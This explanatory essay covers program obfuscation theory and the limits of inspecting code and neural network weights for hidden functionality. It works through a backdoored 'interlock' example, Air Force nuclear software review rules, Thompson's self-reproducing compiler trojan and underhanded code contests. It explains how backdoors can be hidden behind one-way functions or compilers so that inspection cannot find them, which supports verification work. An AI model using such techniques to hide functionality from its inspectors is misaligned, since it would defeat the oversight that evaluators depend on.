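# Program obfuscation theory and the limits of inspecting code and neural network weights

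## What it means to inspect a program for hidden functionality

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same results but a reader learns nothing useful from its text. Obfuscation theory, a branch of cryptography, studies how far such rewriting can go. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues first announced its founding results in 2001 and set them out in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010).

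The theory matters outside cryptography because it bears on inspection. Suppose a contractor delivers the complete code of a safety device, or a company hands over every number that defines a neural network, and an inspector has to determine whether the system does anything beyond its stated purpose. *Hidden functionality* is behaviour built into a program or model that falls outside its stated purpose and does not appear in ordinary use. A *trigger* is an input that activates it. A *backdoor* is hidden functionality that somebody planted deliberately, together with the secret needed to use it. Reviewers of nuclear weapon software have looked for hidden functionality for decades, and evaluators of AI models now face a similar task.

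### Texts, functions and circuits

A program is a text, meaning a finite string of symbols, and also a function, meaning a rule that pairs every possible input with an output. Many texts compute the same function, since a programmer can rename variables, reorder independent steps or add calculations that cancel out. Hidden functionality is a property of the function, and it exists if some input produces an output that should not occur. An inspector, however, can only read the text or run the program on some inputs.

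An inspector with *black-box access* can only choose inputs and see outputs. An inspector with *white-box access* has the full code or, for a neural network, the full architecture and weights. White-box access is never worse, since anyone who has the code can also run it. Barak and colleagues attribute its extra value to the fact that a program is a short description of a function whose complete table of inputs and outputs may be astronomically long, and other programs can take that description as input. Black-box access is enough for some questions, such as whether a program outputs 0 on the all-zero input, which takes a single query to answer.

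Proofs in this field mostly treat programs as Boolean circuits. Iozzi and Trevisan (2023), in *Handout NP4*, describe a circuit as a set of gates joined by wires without loops, where each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of its input bits. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. Little generality is lost, because if an algorithm takes t steps on inputs of a given length, a circuit of roughly t² gates computes the same results for that length. A small circuit simulates one step of the machine, and t copies in a row simulate the whole run. Every function of n bits has a circuit of fewer than 3 × 2^n gates. For 128 bits, that bound is about 10^39 gates, enough to encode the function's output for every possible input, but the programs people write have far smaller circuits.

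A neural network is a program too. It passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called *weights*, adds the products and applies a fixed simple function to the sum. A large language model has billions of weights or more, which are set by a training procedure rather than written by programmers. The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time to improve the outputs on example data. The architecture, the plan of layers and connections, takes comparatively little ordinary code, so almost everything particular to a trained model is in its weights.

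Computers store weights to finite precision, so a network with a bounded input and a bounded running time is equivalent to a (very large) circuit. Conversely, a network can implement any circuit using units that output 1 when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A unit with two weights of 1 computes AND of two bits if its threshold is 1.5, and OR if its threshold is 0.5. A unit with a single weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes NOT. Weights can therefore encode any circuit, and results about the hardest circuits also apply to the hardest networks. This does not establish whether training ever produces such networks.

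### The interlock program

A toy example makes the inspector's problem concrete. The *interlock program* reads a message of 128 bits and answers "release" or "hold". One half of the message should carry one person's consent and the other half a second person's, and the program should answer "release" only when both consents are valid. It comes in three versions:

- The clean interlock checks the two consents and does nothing else.
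- The plain interlock has an extra branch, which answers "release" when the message equals one fixed string written out in the code.
- The locked interlock has an extra branch, which applies a one-way function to the message and answers "release" when the result equals a constant stored in the code.

Testing will not tell them apart. A tester who tries a billion messages a second for a century gets through about 3.2 × 10^18 of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible messages, or roughly one part in 10^20. If whoever wrote the plain interlock picked its trigger at random, that fraction is also the tester's chance of having hit it. Choosing messages cleverly does not improve the odds, because every answer matches the clean program's until the tester hits the trigger. A million such testers would still cover only one part in 10^14. Barak and colleagues make the general point that black-box access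 does not let anyone distinguish a circuit that accepts exactly one randomly chosen input from a circuit that accepts none.

The plain interlock is easy to find with white-box access. Its extra branch needs at most 256 gates (up to 128 NOT gates and 127 AND gates for the comparison, and one OR gate to join it to the rest of the program). A reader who reaches those lines sees the branch and its trigger together.

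The locked interlock is different because it relies on a *one-way function*, a function f that is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. More exactly, if someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every efficient procedure has a negligible chance of finding any input x′ with f(x′) = f(x). A procedure is *efficient* if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A probability is *negligible* if, as the input length n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and the inverse of every other polynomial in n. Login systems store a one-way function of each password instead of the password itself, so a thief who copies the file still cannot log in. The locked interlock stores its key the same way, so an inspector can see the lock in the code but cannot find the key.

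The inspector may not even be able to tell whether a trigger exists. A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random. Suppose the function in the extra branch is a generator that turns 128 bits into 256. If the author ran it on a random message and stored the result, that message is a trigger. If the author stored 256 random bits instead, the branch is almost certainly dead code, because the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, and a random constant is one of them with probability at most 2^−128. An inspector who could efficiently tell these two cases apart could also efficiently distinguish the generator's output from random strings, which is impossible by definition.

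These definitions describe growth with input length, so strictly speaking they guarantee nothing about a specific length, such as 128 bits. At a fixed length, cryptographers judge security by how much computation the best known attack requires.

### Why undecidability is not the obstacle

Well-known theorems imply that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has hidden functionality. The halting problem, which goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm does this correctly for every program. Given any program P, one can write an interlock that first runs P and then, if P stops, answers "release" to every message. This interlock has hidden functionality exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector of hidden functionality would solve the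 halting problem.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the general statement, now known as Rice's theorem. It concerns programs that list sets of whole numbers. If some of those sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has the property. Rice limited the claim to general methods: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem still holds when restricted to programs that always return an answer, so requiring every loop to end would not by itself make hidden functionality decidable.

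Whether a program has hidden functionality becomes decidable when its inputs and running time are limited. Rice's theorem covers programs that accept infinitely many inputs. The interlock accepts only 2^128 messages and runs for a bounded number of steps on each, so a procedure that tries every message always finishes with the right answer. The same is true of weapon code that reads fixed-length messages and runs in fixed memory up to a time limit. The real barrier is the time required, since trying every message on the interlock at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

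### Finding a trigger is circuit satisfiability

An inspector can write the condition that guards a suspicious branch as a circuit C that outputs 1 when the branch runs. The inspector wants to know whether any message x gives C(x) = 1. This is the *circuit satisfiability* problem, which is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked efficiently. In this case, running the circuit once checks a proposed trigger. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it.

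Iozzi and Trevisan's short proof starts from the fact that every NP problem has an efficient checker, which takes an instance of the problem and a proposed solution and outputs yes or no. They turn the checker into a circuit, fix the input wires that carry the instance, and leave free those that carry the solution. The resulting circuit outputs yes on some input exactly when the instance has a solution. A fast method of finding triggers in arbitrary circuits would therefore also factor large numbers, produce optimal timetables and break the ciphers in everyday use.

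Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, proved the original result for logical formulas by studying how hard it is to recognise a tautology, a formula that is true whatever values its variables take. This is the version that matters most to an inspector, because "this branch never opens" is a claim of that form. Cook presented the tautology problem as the bounded analogue of the halting problem, but noted that the argument that proves halting undecidable apparently cannot be adapted to prove that tautologies are hard to recognise. Whether they are hard to recognise is still unknown. This is the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with efficiently checkable solutions can also be solved efficiently.

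On the same day in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists had treated it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. An Oxford researcher cited by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. The claim that it is hard in the worst case to prove a program has no hidden functionality therefore still rests on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which few specialists doubt.

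An inspector who finds a trigger can show it to a sceptic, who can confirm it by running the program once. There is no known way to give a comparably short proof that an arbitrary circuit has no trigger.

If one-way functions exist, then for some programs a reader can extract facts about behaviour from the code that efficient testing would miss, however the author has written it. Barak and colleagues considered a scaled-down version of Rice's theorem, which conjectures that whenever an efficient procedure can decide a property of a function from any circuit that computes it, an efficient procedure can also decide that property with black-box access. They could not settle this conjecture, but they showed that a broader version, which covers questions posed only about a restricted collection of circuits, is false under the same assumption.

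### Hard programs, adversaries and the inspector's choice

NP-completeness concerns worst-case difficulty, and most programs are much easier to inspect than the worst case. The plain interlock is also an instance of circuit satisfiability, and a reader can solve it at a glance. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, observes that two problems can both be NP-complete even though one is easy on most instances that arise in practice. So it helps to ask separately whether hard programs exist, whether an adversary can produce them on demand, and whether an inspector must accept them.

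Impagliazzo's survey describes several worlds that current knowledge does not exclude, which differ in whether hard problems exist and whether anyone can produce them. In each world, a Professor Grouse tries to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Gauss cannot solve but that Grouse can then answer in front of the class. A saboteur is in Grouse's position, since a backdoor has to defeat the inspector while remaining usable by its author. In "Algorithmica", P equals NP or something close to it holds, and the inspector finds every trigger. In "Heuristica", hard instances exist but finding them is intractable, so Grouse might spend a week looking for a problem that takes Gauss a day to solve.

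In "Pessiland", hard instances are easy to generate, but nobody can generate them along with their solutions, because one-way functions do not exist. Anyone who sees the finished problem can work back to the random choices that went into it, and from those to the answer. An adversary in Pessiland could write a branch that no inspector could rule out, but the adversary could not trigger it either. If one-way functions exist, the adversary can pick the answer first and compute a hard problem from it, which is how the locked interlock gets its constant.

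No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo does not guess which of his five worlds is the real one, but *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a summary on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that most computer scientists would name one of the two that have one-way functions. Advances in AI have not overturned that view. A later post on the same blog, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), describes the present as "Optiland", where computing already delivers most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes stay unbroken. In that situation, an inspector's tools keep improving on ordinary programs but still cannot unlock a branch protected by good cryptography.

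Whether an inspector must accept such a program depends on the rules and the inspector's authority. An inspector who cannot find the key to the locked interlock can still reject it, because checking two consents does not require an unexplained constant, and a rejection does not require proof that the branch is live. This policy burdens honest authors, since a legitimate interlock might store its valid consent codes in one-way form, for the same reason that login systems do, and the proper check would then look much like the improper branch. To distinguish the two, an inspector with the power to refuse can require the author to explain where each constant came from and why the program needs it, and can reject the program for lack of an explanation alone.

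## How nuclear weapon software is written for suspicious reviewers, 1970s to the present

An inspector who can reject a program for lack of an explanation can also dictate how developers write it. The US Air Force does this for the software in its nuclear weapon systems. Its rules restrict which languages developers may use and how they divide a program into parts, so that independent reviewers can read the code and look for sabotage.

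### From Minuteman to cross-check analysis

Early missile software was hard to read. In 1972 the Air Force commissioned Autonetics, the contractor for the Minuteman III intercontinental missile's onboard software, to study how engineers had developed and tested that software. Brosius (1973), in *Software Validation Study*, reconstructed the work from meeting minutes, internal letters and the engineers' memories. The programmers had used machine language, the numeric instructions that a processor executes directly, and had organised the program around the rotation of the computer's memory, which served as its clock. Memory was so scarce that the program had few separable parts that a reader could study one at a time.

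Brosius called the testing of the program itself "relatively unstructured, undisciplined" and only marginally adequate even for the needs of the time. The contractor relied heavily on tests of the whole missile system instead. The Air Force had asked for the study because it was worried about cost, development time and quality. Sabotage is a separate concern, since an insider who adds a way to launch the missile wants the software to pass every quality test.

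By February 1994 the U.S. Air Force had a written procedure for checking critical software to counter threats of unauthorized launch. Its *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994) called for a *Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis* (NSCCA), in which an organisation independent of the contractor would analyse and test the software. The instruction replaced two regulations, dated August 1987 and December 1988. A companion manual, *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), set minimum design criteria and covered the evaluation of both software and equipment. These documents show that cross-check analysis grew out of older regulations, but they do not establish the year in which reviewers first carried one out.

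Analytic Design Laboratories, a contractor that proposed tools for checking nuclear weapon software, described why the checking is difficult. Testers can confirm that a missile launches after it accepts the proper codes, but they cannot confirm in the same way that it is unable to launch without them, because that is a claim about every other input. Engineers call this a negative requirement and conventionally regard it as untestable. Like the claim "this branch never opens", it has no known short proof in general.

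### Critical Signals

The current rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119). The department issued the manual in March 2020 to replace a 2012 edition and amended it in August 2022.

Chapter 3 identifies the software that matters most by following *Critical Signals*. A Critical Signal is an action or message that helps ready, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. The manual lists seven types, including Prearm, Release and the Safing Command. Prearm is a first, reversible consent at the start of a mission. Release is the separation of the weapon from an aircraft. The Safing Command puts the weapon into a state where even the final release or launch action would not detonate it.

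Critical Signals are supposed to start with a deliberate act by an authorized person. Software can break that link by creating or passing on a signal that nobody authorized, or by failing to send a Safing Command when it should. The Air Force generally treats a failure to release the weapon when ordered as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. Reviewers therefore have to look for hidden code that arms or releases the weapon without permission, and for hidden code that stops it from becoming safe.

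Under this scheme, the interlock program's answer "release" would be a Critical Signal. Its two consents resemble the two distinct human affirmations that paragraph 8.11.5 requires before software may issue the final irreversible signal.

Under paragraph 3.2.1, a component has an impact on a Critical Signal if it was designed to interpret the signal, or if it could alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates the weapon or keeps it from returning to a safe state. A converter that passes along an encrypted signal has no such impact. The program office, which manages the weapon system for the Air Force, must trace every Critical Signal from the person to the weapon, list each component on the way and state what that component could do to the signal (3.4.2).

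This analysis largely determines where reviewers spend their effort. Paragraph 5.1.2 calls for an NSCCA of any component that initiates, impacts or validates a Critical Signal, and of any component that shares unpartitioned memory with software that impacts such a signal, since code in the same memory could interfere with that software. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep critical software small and separate.

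### Rules on the form of the code

Reviewers evaluate the software as *source code*, the text that programmers write and a compiler translates into machine instructions. Under paragraph 4.4.3.1, all source code, including code generated by a tool, "should be intelligible and easily audited" by the reviewers. Developers cannot satisfy this with a clear design model and an unreadable program generated from it, because reviewers may use models and documentation but may not rely on them alone (4.4.3.2). The manual also counts scripts, configuration files and data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does (2.1.1.1), so developers cannot avoid review by moving behaviour into those files.

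The legibility rule is a recommendation. It uses "should" and has no tier number, while the manual's binding requirements use "shall" and carry a tier number that shows who may waive them. But most of the specific rules on form in chapters 8 and 9 are binding, and they give "intelligible" a more definite meaning. Each also removes a place where a saboteur could hide something.

Paragraph 8.2.7 requires a hierarchical design, in which developers divide the program by function and limit how the parts interact. The lowest-level components that directly initiate or pass on a Critical Signal must serve no other purpose (8.2.8). This keeps a saboteur from hiding a release command in a large routine that mostly does something else. If a component exists only to check two consents and return "release", every line in it must have a reason related to that task.

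Developers must also trace the nuclear safety requirements through design and code to the tests (8.2.3), so a reviewer can check which requirement a line serves. Tracing matters because legitimate programs also contain many strange constants. Paragraph 8.12.2 requires internal command words to be complex bit patterns that differ from one another in as many positions as is practical, so that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid command into another. The extra constants in the plain and locked interlocks would look much like these command words, but a reviewer could not trace them to any requirement.

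Paragraph 8.15.2 bans *global variables*, which are stored values that any part of a program can read or change. They let distant parts influence each other in ways that a reader of either part could easily miss. Without them, a reviewer can judge a component largely by its declared inputs and outputs, which makes it practical to review a long program piece by piece.

Under paragraph 8.2.9, developers may use open-source or commercial software only if its source code is available and they have reviewed it to the level that certification requires. Operating systems are an important exception.

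The Department of the Air Force also wants the code that reviewers approve to be the code that later runs. Software must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of any other application (8.4). The processor's memory protection must enforce this by making program code read-only and preventing the processor from executing stored data as instructions (9.3.1). If the software detects an unauthorized change to its code while running, it must return to a safe state and stop all Critical Signals (8.10.8).

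Under paragraph 9.2, developers of new software should use Ada, C or C++ and must follow an industry coding standard that restricts the language's riskier features. They need approval to use assembly language, a notation that closely matches machine instructions, so a program written the way Minuteman III's was would now need it. They may not use just-in-time compilation, which generates machine instructions while the program runs, and the software must have the same memory layout every time it runs. These rules give a saboteur less opportunity to make the program behave one way in the laboratory and another way in the field.

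Flash memory wears out, so many devices move data around to spread the wear. The Air Force objects that the changing addresses reduce confidence in verification, and paragraph 8.8.2 bans the practice for stored data that can directly affect software with influence over Critical Signals. The ban does not apply if the developer tests the address-translation software on every possible combination of addresses. Such exhaustive testing is feasible only for a component with few enough inputs, which excludes the interlock with its 2^128 messages.

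### What coverage testing shows on the interlock

Paragraph 8.15.1 prohibits unused code. The preferred check is *statement coverage testing*, in which testers run the program under a tool that records which statements execute, then examine any that never ran.

A tester who knows what the interlock is meant to do but has never read its code can cover the specified cases with four messages: both consents valid, only the first valid, only the second valid, and neither valid. These four tests execute every statement in the clean interlock.

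The plain interlock also compares each message with the fixed string. None of the four messages matches, so the statement in the extra branch, which answers "release", never runs. All four answers are correct, so a tester who looked only at answers would pass the program. But the coverage tool lists that statement as the only one no test reached, and a reviewer who reads it finds a second way to get a release.

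The locked interlock gives the same result. The four tests run the comparison with the stored constant but never run the statement it guards. The tool reports that statement whether or not any message would open the branch, so the reviewer does not have to invert the one-way function or determine whether a trigger exists.

Random messages will almost certainly miss the trigger, which defeats ordinary testing but lets coverage testing flag the statement as never executed. A few minutes of testing will therefore expose the statement as well as a century would.

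An uncovered statement does not prove sabotage, because legitimate programs also contain code for rare hardware faults that testers cannot easily produce. The Department of the Air Force tells developers to remove obsolete code if they cannot test it, and to document any inherently untestable code (8.15.1.1 and 8.15.1.2). It also recommends *fuzzing*, feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, as an aid to coverage testing. The developer of the locked interlock would have to describe the extra branch in the certification papers and explain why no test can reach it, and an acceptable explanation is hard to imagine.

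The manual calls statement coverage a conclusive way to prove that software has no unused code. Full coverage does prove this, in the sense that every statement has run at least once, but it does not show what those statements would do on other inputs.

### What cross-check analysis adds

The Air Force has three levels of verification for this software. Regression testing, the lightest, repeats existing tests after a change that is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. A Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation checks that the software meets the nuclear safety requirements. A Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) checks this and also that the software does nothing else that is harmful.

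According to paragraph 4.6.1, other software evaluations assume that deficiencies are unintentional, whereas an NSCCA looks for deliberate ones. Paragraph 4.6.4 requires reviewers to verify that the system performs authorized functions when it is authorized to, "and nothing else". *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, a U.S. Air Force standard for nuclear certification, similarly describes the purpose as ensuring that the program cannot act in any way that could contribute to a nuclear safety violation.

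Because malice is assumed, the reviewers must be independent of the developer and write their own procedures for finding sabotage (4.6.7). They must not share their methods or plans with the developer (4.6.11). When they report a fault, the report should not reveal which procedure found it (5.2.1), so that a saboteur on the development team cannot learn from a failed attempt how to prepare the next one. If a fault looks deliberate, the reviewers must report it directly to the nuclear weapon safety office at the Air Force Safety Center (5.2.2). They must also protect the analysis from sabotage (4.6.10), and they finish by confirming that the delivered software matches the software they reviewed.

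The requirement that software do its job and "nothing else" is a negative one, so verifying it is intractable in the worst case. Reviewers avoid the worst case because developers must deliver small, single-purpose components with no unused code, and the Air Force can refuse to certify software that breaks these rules.

The manual repeatedly states that verification should "prove" compliance, but a team could complete all four methods it lists (test, demonstration, inspection and analysis) without producing a mathematical proof. According to paragraph 5.3, inspection and analysis are generally suitable for showing that software complies with the rules, but running the software is more likely to reveal anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems.

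### A signal the software does not contain

Most of these rules make code easier to read, but two of them limit the code's access to the *unique signal*, the pattern that conveys the Prearm command. Source code and configuration files may not contain this pattern in a directly usable form (8.11.7), and the software may assemble it only as a result of an operator's action (8.11.8).

Suppose the interlock is changed so that the weapon ignores the word "release" and responds only to one particular 64-bit pattern. The two people supply this pattern along with their consents, and the program only passes it on. Even if reviewers missed the extra branch in the plain interlock, the weapon would not respond, because the branch would have no pattern to send. A saboteur could still make the program jump to the sending step at a chosen moment, but would have to guess the pattern, with one chance in about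 1.8 × 10^19 of being right.

The words "directly usable" allow software to hold material from which it builds the pattern once the operator has acted. If the software held all of that material, a hidden branch could build the pattern without the operator, and reviewers would have to find the branch by reading the code. The protection is independent of the reviewers' skill only if the operator supplies an essential part of the material that exists nowhere in the system beforehand.

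After sending the pattern, the software must overwrite every memory location that held it (8.11.10), which leaves other code less time to copy it. The software also must not try to repair a damaged unique signal or authorization code, except through standard mathematical error correction (8.11.9). Code allowed to repair an almost-correct signal could produce a valid one that no operator had entered.

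The Department of the Air Force similarly accepts less reading of a component's code when encryption limits the information available to the component. A component has no safety impact on a Critical Signal if it relays the signal in encrypted form and cannot interpret or meaningfully alter it (3.2.2). An update to such a component may need only regression testing (5.1.3.3).

This approach has no counterpart for the Safing Command. A saboteur who wants a weapon to stay armed needs the software to omit a message, which requires no secret. The manual addresses that risk with ordinary requirements, such as giving Safing Commands priority over all other messages (8.11.13), and reviewers must inspect the code to check that it meets them.

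### What the reviewers do not read

Several kinds of software are exempt from some or all of this. The National Security Agency certifies the software in equipment it provides, and the Department of Energy, which supplies the warheads, does the same for its own. The Air Force does not repeat their work if the software runs under the conditions they qualified it for (2.4 and 2.5). Some commercial software that controls storage and maintenance facilities is also exempt, for example if it has been on the market for at least five years under a common license and the facility uses it as its makers intended (2.2.2.2). A program office that cannot meet a requirement may apply for a deviation (2.7).

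The most consequential exemption is for the *real-time operating system*, the layer of software that decides when each program runs and controls its access to memory. Developers do not have to analyse its source code if the product counts as mature (8.2.9 and 9.5.6). The product must have been on sale for at least five years, and its maker must have updated the scheduler's core less than twice a year on average but added functions and fixed defects at least once a year.

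A record like that is good evidence against common accidental faults, which many customers would have run into, but much weaker evidence against hidden functionality, because ordinary customers would never supply the trigger. The exemption also covers the operating system, which is a particularly sensitive layer. Paragraph 9.5.7 requires it to keep programs in separate areas of memory, which helps protect critical software from code that received less scrutiny.

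Compilers do not need certification either (8.2.10), although a sabotaged compiler could add functions that the source code does not show. Developers should choose mature tools from reputable suppliers, and must acquire them in a way that prevents anyone from inserting malicious code into a weapon system. One accepted method is a *blind buy*, in which the seller does not learn that the tool is for nuclear weapon software (8.2.11). This makes it hard for a supplier to target the Air Force, but does not protect against a compiler that its maker has sabotaged for every customer.

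### The 2025 rewrite

In June 2025 the Air Force Safety Center hosted a three-day workshop to rewrite DAFMAN 91-119, with more than 80 weapons safety experts from the Air Force, other government bodies and industry. According to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, the organisers wanted to improve the safety criteria, give acquisition programs more flexibility and keep pace with "emerging technology", though the announcement does not name AI or machine learning as an example. A photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) says that one session took place at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico on June 4 and that the update was expected to be published later in 2025.

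The new edition appears to be late. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications website still offered the 2020 manual with its 2022 changes. The Department of the Air Force reissued the parent policy directive, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), in January, but mainly to update its references and format. Neither the directive nor the current manual mentions machine learning.

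## What readable source code can still hide, and what proofs add, 1984 to 2026

The Air Force's rules on the form of code help a reviewer only if the program that runs does what its source code appears to do. It may not, because the compiler or processor can change the program's behavior, or because a skilled author can write a plain-looking line that does something readers do not expect.

### Thompson's compiler

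A compiler is itself a program, compiled by an earlier compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how a dishonest programmer could exploit this. He altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login command, the result accepted a second password that he knew. Because anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration, he made the compiler add it again whenever it compiled its own source code, then deleted it from that source. The source code of the compiler and the login command was now clean, but every new compiler built from the clean source still put the backdoor in the login command.

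Thompson had read of the possibility in an Air Force document he could no longer identify. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the first public description to Karger and Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an early operating system. Karger and Schell had noticed that a trap door in a compiler written in its own language could survive recompilation.

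The same attack would defeat most of the checks on the interlock program. Reviewers could read the clean interlock, trace every line to a requirement and approve it, while a corrupted compiler turned it into the machine instructions of the plain interlock. Statement coverage testing would show full coverage, because no source statement corresponds to the extra branch. Recompiling with the same compiler would produce the same instructions.

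Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and that they can trust only code they created entirely themselves. He noted that an assembler, a loader or processor microcode could be altered in the same way, and he expected the changes to be harder to detect at lower levels.

His argument holds for source code, but it doesn't rule out other checks. The extra branch is still in the machine instructions, where a patient reader could find it, although Wheeler considers it impractical to repeatedly review an industrial compiler's executable in depth. The corrupted compiler also has to recognise the programs it targets, so whoever corrupts it needs to know roughly what those programs' source code will look like.

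### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, checks whether a compiler's executable really corresponds to its source code. The inspector needs the executable, its source code and the source code of its parent, meaning the compiler that supposedly produced it. (A compiler can be its own parent, in which case the two source texts are the same.) The inspector also needs a second, trusted compiler, and then proceeds as follows:

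1. Compile the parent's source code with the trusted compiler. This gives a working copy of the parent.
2. Use that copy to compile the source code of the compiler under test.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the executable under test.

A single compilation would not be enough, because two unaltered compilers usually generate different machine instructions for the same source code. The copy from step 1 will therefore differ from the original parent. But both came from the same source code, so they should behave the same way, and in step 2 the copy should produce exactly the executable that an unaltered parent would have produced. If the executable under test contains Thompson's alteration, the comparison fails, because the alteration is in neither source text.

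Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted and GCC, a large compiler used in industry. Several attempts on GCC that should have worked failed at first, and Wheeler and a colleague had to find out why.

The trusted compiler must translate the parent's source code correctly, but it can have other flaws. The parent must be deterministic, since the outputs of a compiler that writes the current time into them would never match. To pass the check, an attacker must also corrupt the trusted compiler so that it reproduces the same alteration, which is much harder if the two compilers have unrelated origins.

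Wheeler's method reduces Thompson's problem to ordinary code review. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code of the compiler and then that of the weapon program.

### How the Air Force checks the delivered executable

The Department of the Air Force uses a simpler comparison. Under paragraph 4.6.2 of its software manual, reviewers should finish a cross-check analysis by recompiling the source code, disassembling the result where necessary and comparing it bit for bit with the software the developer delivered. This catches a developer who shows reviewers clean source code and delivers an executable built from something else.

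The comparison would mean little if the developer also supplied the compiler, so paragraph 4.6.8 requires the reviewers to assemble their own tools. The developer should hand over only what the reviewers need to duplicate its environment, and they should get everything else from the original provider, such as the company that sells the tool. If someone corrupted the compiler on the developer's machines, the reviewers' fresh copy would produce a different executable. Acquiring the tools independently is mandatory, but the comparison is only recommended.

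Because the reviewers duplicate the developer's environment, they use the same compiler. If its maker corrupted every copy, the developer's and the reviewers' executables would contain the same hidden branch and would match. Diverse double-compiling could reveal this, provided the reviewers had the compiler's source code.

The Air Force relies instead on the blind buys of compilers described earlier (paragraph 8.2.11), which keep a compiler maker from knowing its target the way Thompson knew his. The reviewers do not have to verify the purchase if the developer manages these tools under a supply chain risk plan, so this protection depends partly on procurement paperwork.

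### Short, innocent-looking code

Matching executables do not help if the source code contains hidden functionality that reviewers miss. Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, runs the Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to write C code that would pass an informal review while doing something harmful. He organised the 2015 contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It was the first contest he organised with a partner, according to the Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

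The contest's task, as Åkesson describes it in *Faking Fissile Material*, was to help Country A verify that Country B was destroying real warheads under a disarmament treaty. Contestants had to write a function that compares an object's measured radiation with a reference measurement and reports whether the two match. They also had to include a flaw that would let Country B pass off a fake as a warhead, and that would look like an honest mistake if anyone found it.

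Craver (2016) reports in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that the contest received more than 40 entries. About a third of them exploited the same quirk of computer arithmetic, and few of those made the shortlist. Some assumed that Country B could tamper with the input data, some needed contrived conditions, and others skipped a check that careful C programmers look for. The judges found one runner-up suspicious because it copied the measurements into a more elaborate structure than a simple comparison needs. Another runner-up's flaw was a single missing letter, though Craver doubted that a country could produce the measurement needed to exploit it.

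Åkesson won with code that Craver described as "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". Craver said that the code misbehaves under realistic conditions that an adversary could create.

Many of the entries had no separate branch for the misbehaviour. The same statements that compared genuine measurements correctly gave the wrong answer for certain unusual ones. Ordinary tests would execute all of them, so a coverage tool would flag nothing. This is a more serious problem for reviewers than the extra branch in the plain or locked interlock.

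In other entries, the trigger was a change to the computer, such as its clock or the number of available processors. Inspection experts told the judges that nobody could completely rule out such tampering, because of who has physical custody of the machines. A reviewer reading only the comparison function would need to know what else on the computer can affect it.

The contest shows that a short, readable function can contain hidden functionality, but it does not show how often reviewers would miss it. The judges knew that every entry hid something and rewarded the most convincing disguises. A restrictive coding standard like the one the Air Force requires for new software would probably have excluded some of the tricks, but contestants did not have to follow one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative pointed out that arms control had no standards for writing or reviewing such code.

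### Old processors for warhead inspection

Thompson's remark about microcode matters especially in warhead inspection, where two countries that distrust each other have to rely on the same computer. A warhead's radiation reveals design secrets, so inspectors use an *information barrier*, a device that measures the radiation but displays only whether the object matches. The inspected country worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspecting country worries that it will approve a fake.

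*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* describes a 2016 prototype built around the Red Pitaya, a single-board computer. The board's fast converters and programmable logic replaced several separate components between the radiation sensor and the finished spectrum. This left fewer parts to inspect, but each modern chip contains far more circuitry than an inspector can examine.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser have proposed using processors from the 1970s instead. Such a chip has thousands of transistors, whereas a modern one can have billions, so an extra circuit would be much harder to hide and much easier to find. An old chip also offers the same protection as a blind buy, because its manufacturer could not have prepared it for a treaty inspection decades later. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the chip is not a modern imitation.

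Using an old processor limits only what someone can hide in the hardware. A flawed comparison function like those in the contest would give the same wrong answer on any processor that ran it correctly.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Reviewers miss underhanded code because they judge what a line does from how it looks. *Formal verification* replaces that judgement with a mathematical proof that the program, as modelled, meets its specification on every possible run. The *model* defines exactly what each instruction does, and the *specification* states in the same mathematical language what the program must do.

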